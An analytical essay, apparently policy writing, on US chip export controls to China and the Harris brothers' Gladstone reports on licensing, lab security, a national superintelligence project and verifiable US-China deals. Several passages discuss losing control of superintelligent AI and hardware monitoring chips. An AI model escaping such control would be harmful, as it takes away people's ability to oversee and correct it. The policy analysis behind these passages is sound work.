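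Jeremie said on the same podcast that he expected that output to grow slowly because China lacks ASML's best machines. Those machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength can print fine detail in one pass. China has only the older generation, so its factories need three or four passes for the same chip, which slows production and eventually makes it uneconomic. He thought China could get a couple more generations of chips this way. If he is right, the restrictions on machines hold Huawei back more than Nvidia's sales could, and the government could keep those restrictions whatever it decides about the H20.

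Another reply is that Beijing will support Huawei regardless. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that selling chips gave China "a bridge" from its present shortage to its goal of self-reliance. AI Central notes that China launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, long before Washington loosened its rules, but the fund also came after the controls of 2022 and 2023 and may partly have been a response to them. AI Central argues more convincingly that each American reversal taught Chinese planners that Washington could cut off the supply again. A policy that keeps changing therefore encourages them to invest in Huawei without denying them chips for long.

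Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) gives a different reason to sell. It argues that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence is close, and that progress had plateaued. AI systems have improved rapidly since February 2026, so the claim of a plateau has not held up. Anthropic told the government in 2025 that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and that the time for controls was "now—not later". Like Nvidia, Anthropic has a commercial stake in the controls, because it competes with Chinese laboratories.

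### From the H20 to the H200

American policy soon moved away from the broad bans that Harris and Harris wanted. Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* that the Trump administration reversed its H20 restriction in July 2025, three months after imposing it. The following month, Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed the new terms, under which the government would take 15% of the proceeds. Guests on Lawfare's *Export Controls* worried about the effect on the allied coalition behind the controls. Asking the Dutch to give up sales for security is awkward when the US government is taking a share of the proceeds from Nvidia's.

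In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator called the decision "a disaster" on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), BIS formalised the change on 13 January 2026. It would consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The main threshold set in 2023 was a score of 4,800, so chips more than four times as powerful could now qualify for sale to China.

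The new rule scrutinises buyers more closely. Sellers must certify, among other things, that their customers have sufficient security procedures and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from American users (Mayer Brown, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. Washington adopted something like the brothers' preference for vetting customers, but moved in the opposite direction from them on which chips to ban.

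On Last Week in AI that month, Harris objected that H200 sales would reduce American companies' own supply. TSMC can make H200 and Blackwell processors in parallel, but both need the same advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Packaging capacity was already short. If officials take "foundry capacity" to mean only processor manufacturing, sellers could meet the condition and still displace Blackwell chips.

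The effect is probably modest, though. The Gladstone report estimated that TSMC could package almost 11 million H100s a year at the end of 2024 and said this capacity was growing quickly. Making the 1.3 million H200s that Nvidia lacked would take about 12% of it.

### Smuggling, Blackwell chips and remote access

On the Monday Trump announced the H200 decision, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas publicised Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network accused of smuggling chips to China. ChinaTalk gives the prosecutors' figure of $160 million for the goods. At $27,000 each, that would buy about 6,000 chips, or 6% of Fist's estimate for 2024. The case supports the view that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but it cannot confirm his total. It also shows a limit of whitelists. A buyer inside the United States needs no export licence, so a smuggler can buy chips there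 and ship them out under false papers without applying for approval as a foreign customer.

The allegation about DeepSeek is less well established. In February 2026 reports emerged that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The aggregator gentic.news' *export controls* qualifies this claim with "reportedly", and the claim that the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia with "potentially". The location matters because chips in Inner Mongolia would mean that somebody had broken the export rules, whereas a Chinese company could often lawfully rent the same chips in another country at that time. If the allegation is true, Harris was too confident when he said that China could not get Blackwell chips. It would not show that the chips were unimportant, since DeepSeek would have taken a considerable risk to use them.

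Renting differs from smuggling because no chip has to enter China. The export-control pages of the Gladstone report do not address it, but the diffusion rule did. Buyers in allied countries who used the rule's main exemption had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing power to train the most advanced models. That condition ended with the rest of the rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown notes that the January 2026 rule again drew attention to remote users in third countries. A whitelist of chip buyers would miss such users unless it also covered whoever rents from the buyers.

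## What Harris wants from the US government

Most of what Harris has asked of the US government concerns American AI labs rather than export controls. In 2024 he and his co-authors wanted the government to license and regulate the labs. By 2025 he was writing about how it might secure them, and perhaps oversee their most advanced work, before China could steal or sabotage it.

### The 2024 action plan

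Gladstone's first report, written for the State Department, came out on 11 March 2024, according to GZERO. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in government, cloud computing, safety organisations and the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the contents do not reflect the department's views.

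The plan addressed the dangers that somebody would use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers would lose control of it. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on developers, set up an observatory to track the field, and control the supply chain, partly through export rules. Congress would then create a permanent regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development and deployment. Congress would also set civil and criminal liability for harm caused by AI. The United States would then try to write the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to verify that countries complied.

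Harris and colleagues measured the strictness of such controls by "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Training takes longer with less compute, so limiting compute gives the government warning time. In their example, the limit was meant to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

A fixed limit would not keep the training time at 18 months for long. RAND reported that better algorithms halve the compute a model needs every eight months. If that continues, after 16 months the same chips could train the same model in four and a half months, unless the worst-case assumptions already allowed for such gains. Under the plan, regulators would update their thresholds, but at this rate they would have to tighten them constantly.

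A commenter on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report*, a blog post about the plan, expected chip companies to lobby against any limit and ask how anyone knew that a given amount of compute made a model dangerous. Breakout time measures how long someone would need to match GPT-4, so it can't show whether a model at that level is a threat.

### The Biden order and Stargate

President Biden's executive order on AI contained a much weaker measure, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Harris discussed the decision on Last Week in AI at the end of that month. He said the order had tried to do "a little bit of everything", mixing national security with provisions on ethics and bias that he considered extraneous. He praised the reporting requirement and wondered whether the administration would bring it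 back. His reaction was mild, given that he had proposed a licensing agency ten months earlier.

DeepSeek's V3 shows the weakness of the threshold he wanted to keep. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so an American company could have trained an equally good model without telling the government.

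On the same episode, Harris discussed Stargate, a plan led by OpenAI to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. He approved of Trump's efforts to relax the environmental rules that slow such construction, but had doubts about Stargate's funding. He said that only $100 billion was secured, and that the backers included an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates and SoftBank, a Japanese investor with Saudi funding. He guessed that most of the money came from the Gulf, but admitted he had not checked. He wanted the government to examine what those investors could demand in return, though he accepted that a project of this size might need foreign state money.

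Harris also complained that OpenAI had poor security and was inviting attention from foreign governments by announcing the project so loudly. The security complaint is the stronger one, because Harris conceded that nobody can hide such buildings. The people he and Edouard interviewed for their next report all agreed that China would notice a superintelligence project from its energy use.

### A government superintelligence project

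In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent twelve months studying what a government-backed project would require, and interviewed people including laboratory researchers, former intelligence officers and data centre builders. Edouard said on The Cognitive Revolution that they did not know at the start whether such a project was a good idea.

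The Harris brothers' findings on physical security are alarming but hard to check. They toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom thought he could disable a key part of it for under $20,000. The facility's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The brothers redacted the method, for understandable reasons. They put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars, so an owner could justify paying for it even without much confidence in the claim. Jeremie later called it a $10 billion facility on the podcast, apparently referring to the same visit, but the written figure of $2 billion is safer to use.

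The supply chain is harder to fix. Every AI server has a small controller that monitors temperature and power, keeps running when the server is off, and can read the software beneath the operating system. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the chips for these controllers, so a spy who compromised its products could get into data centres across the industry. Many of the transformers that supply data centres with electricity contain Chinese parts. Harris and Harris want as many of these components as possible to be made in the United States, which they expect to take years.

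A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model and copy it out undetected. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months. The brothers found that most labs had improved their security since 2024 but still could not withstand an attack by a determined state.

A secure project could still lose control of what it built. The brothers discussed this risk with 12 current or former laboratory researchers, whose typical estimates of it ran from 10% to 80%. The sample is small and came from the brothers' own contacts, and the range is too wide to support a forecast. The estimates do show that some people closest to the work take the danger seriously.

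If the AI system could be controlled, a handful of people would command an extraordinarily powerful technology. The brothers would require several leaders to approve major decisions, protect whistleblowers, and let overseers speak directly to researchers instead of relying on executives. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, but private companies would run it day to day, because most of the officials and specialists they consulted doubted that the government could. Investors would pay for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and taxpayers would fund security, control and oversight.

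The most contentious proposal is to disrupt Chinese AI projects. Harris and Harris want the United States to delay China's progress towards superintelligence, secure its own laboratories, and only then push ahead. Much of the passage on delaying China is redacted, but they write openly of disruption. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that any American company close to superintelligence would provoke China anyway. That argument is plausible for the last stage of a race, but weaker as a defence of starting operations "from day one", when there is no near-superintelligent system for China to fear.

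### What changed between the reports

| Issue | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of developers | A new agency that licenses them | Government supervision of a joint project with private companies |
| Pace of development | Interim safeguards, then licences | Fast, once the work is secure, with fewer environmental rules |
| Other countries | Safeguards in international law, with an agency to verify them | Delay China, and make no deal that depends on trust |
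| Supply chain | Export controls and a joint regime with allies | Broader export controls and more production at home |

Harris's view of the dangers hardly changed. Both reports warn of stolen models and uncontrollable systems, and both describe companies that neglect safety because they are competing with one another. The second report does not propose a licensing agency, but it answers a different question from the first, so the omission does not prove that he had abandoned the idea.

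Harris's position on international agreements, however, did change. The 2024 plan treated them as the last stage of a sequence that the United States could begin. A year later the brothers wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Politics may explain some of the other differences. Jeremie said on The Cognitive Revolution that the AI policy community's anxious caution had put off an administration that prefers builders to regulators. A proposal for a new regulator would have had little chance with that administration.

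### Whether China has penetrated every laboratory

Much of the urgency in the 2025 report comes from its claim that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. The public evidence that the brothers list in a footnote supports a narrower claim. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. A Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, though this is evidence only of an attempt to get in. State-backed hackers also obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. These cases show that China wants American technology and sometimes gets it, but not that it has penetrated every frontier lab.

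The brothers rely on unnamed sources for that. A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence assessed that all the labs were severely penetrated. A former intelligence official described unpublished Google research circulating among Chinese university students, and insiders had told the brothers during the earlier investigation that foreign states regularly stole model weights. These sources may well be right, and people who know about espionage can rarely speak on the record, but readers cannot check their claims.

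Harris and Harris go further and recommend assuming that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret of every American lab and has shared them with its leading companies. They concede that they have no specific information about which companies received the secrets. Liang Wenfeng's complaint that Chinese training was less efficient is hard to reconcile with theft on that scale. Edouard suspects that DeepSeek had little connection to the Chinese state before the end of 2024, which could explain why the company did not receive the secrets, but this explanation is also speculative.

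A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about a colleague who doubted that China had stolen anything, because no comparable open model had appeared there. Jeremie rightly objected that thieves need not publish what they take, but this also means that almost nothing visible from outside could count against his claim of theft. The case for better security does not depend on that claim, because capable attackers want the labs' secrets, the defences are weak, and the public cases are enough to justify spending money on both problems.

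The brothers' treatment of Chinese researchers needs more care because particular people would bear the consequences. They write that Chinese intelligence pressures ethnic Chinese abroad, including some American citizens, by threatening relatives or property in China. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. They also repeat a former security executive's story that Chinese students supposedly panicked during a power cut in Berkeley because they could not make compulsory check-ins with their handlers. The story is at best second-hand, since the executive was relaying what a dormitory supervisor had told investigators.

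None of this shows how many researchers have passed on secrets. It supports checking whether an individual has relatives or assets that Beijing could threaten, which is a better guide to risk than ancestry. The brothers propose individual vetting and a wider scheme for clearing foreign talent, and they acknowledge how much Chinese researchers have contributed to American AI. On the podcast, Jeremie named the internment of Japanese Americans as the extreme that such arguments can lead to.

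### The dilemma over China

Jeremie's central argument on The Cognitive Revolution was that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that the United States cannot currently make a deal with China that it could verify. He said that people who worry about control want everyone to slow down, but understate how hard it is to trust Beijing. National security officials, in his account, think a deal is impossible, conclude that America has to race, and hope that somebody solves the control problem on the way. He had made the same point on Last Week in AI in January.

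Harris's own answer depends on America having a long lead, which would give its researchers time to work on control. Edouard explained that a country can extend its lead by speeding up, but superintelligence then arrives sooner and leaves less time for safety work. He said this leads to operations against China, because slowing a rival extends the lead without losing that time.

A lead over China helps only if the project eventually pauses and uses the extra time. Harris and Harris say the project must be able to halt if controlling the AI looks too difficult, but a project founded to beat China would always have a reason to continue. Its leaders would also need to know how far behind China was, and Jeremie Harris described American knowledge of Chinese progress as terrible.

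The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, read the report as a warning against a national project. He pointed to the number of weaknesses the government would have to fix, the surveillance of researchers, and the concentration of power. He said an America that monitored its scientists so closely would start to resemble China. He preferred to try to rebuild trust, however poor the odds, because he thought Americans shared much more with Chinese people than with AI systems. He conceded that this might be naive.

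Edouard called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test" and replied that most of its security measures were worth taking with or without a national project. That is a good answer on security but not on surveillance or power, which also worried Labenz. They disagreed partly because Labenz was comparing a national project with cooperation, while the brothers were comparing it with several private companies racing with poor security and little oversight. A supervised project looks better than that race, since private executives could also end up with enormous power. Labenz's objection is strongest if cooperation is a real option.

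### Conditions for a deal

Labenz asked what would have to exist before the two countries could strike a grand bargain. Jeremie wanted AI chips sealed in tamper-proof enclosures, or at least ones that would reveal tampering to inspectors. A separate governance chip could then check the processor's inputs and outputs. Each government could confirm that the other was keeping its promises without trusting it. The obstacle is that designing, manufacturing and debugging new chips takes years. He hoped that AI would speed up the work.

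Edouard thought the idea was worth a few billion dollars even though it seemed unlikely to succeed. A cheating government would have the chips and could attack the enclosures for as long as it liked. It might have to break open a million of them to gain much computing power, but the experts he had consulted were still not optimistic.

The brothers' case for demanding so much verification is weaker than their confidence suggests. Jeremie claimed in January that China had violated basically every international security treaty it had joined, but he named none. The report's example of a broken treaty is Russia's violation of the agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Its example about China is the country's growing nuclear arsenal and refusal to discuss it, which is a good reason for caution but not a breach of an agreement. Jeremie also acknowledged that verification had worked for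 some nuclear technology, and the governments involved did not trust each other then either.

The US and Chinese governments have started talking since then. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. An unwritten promise falls far short of the inspections and sealed chips that Harris asked for. The incident channel is closer to what Labenz had in mind, because the two governments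 can use it before they trust each other.
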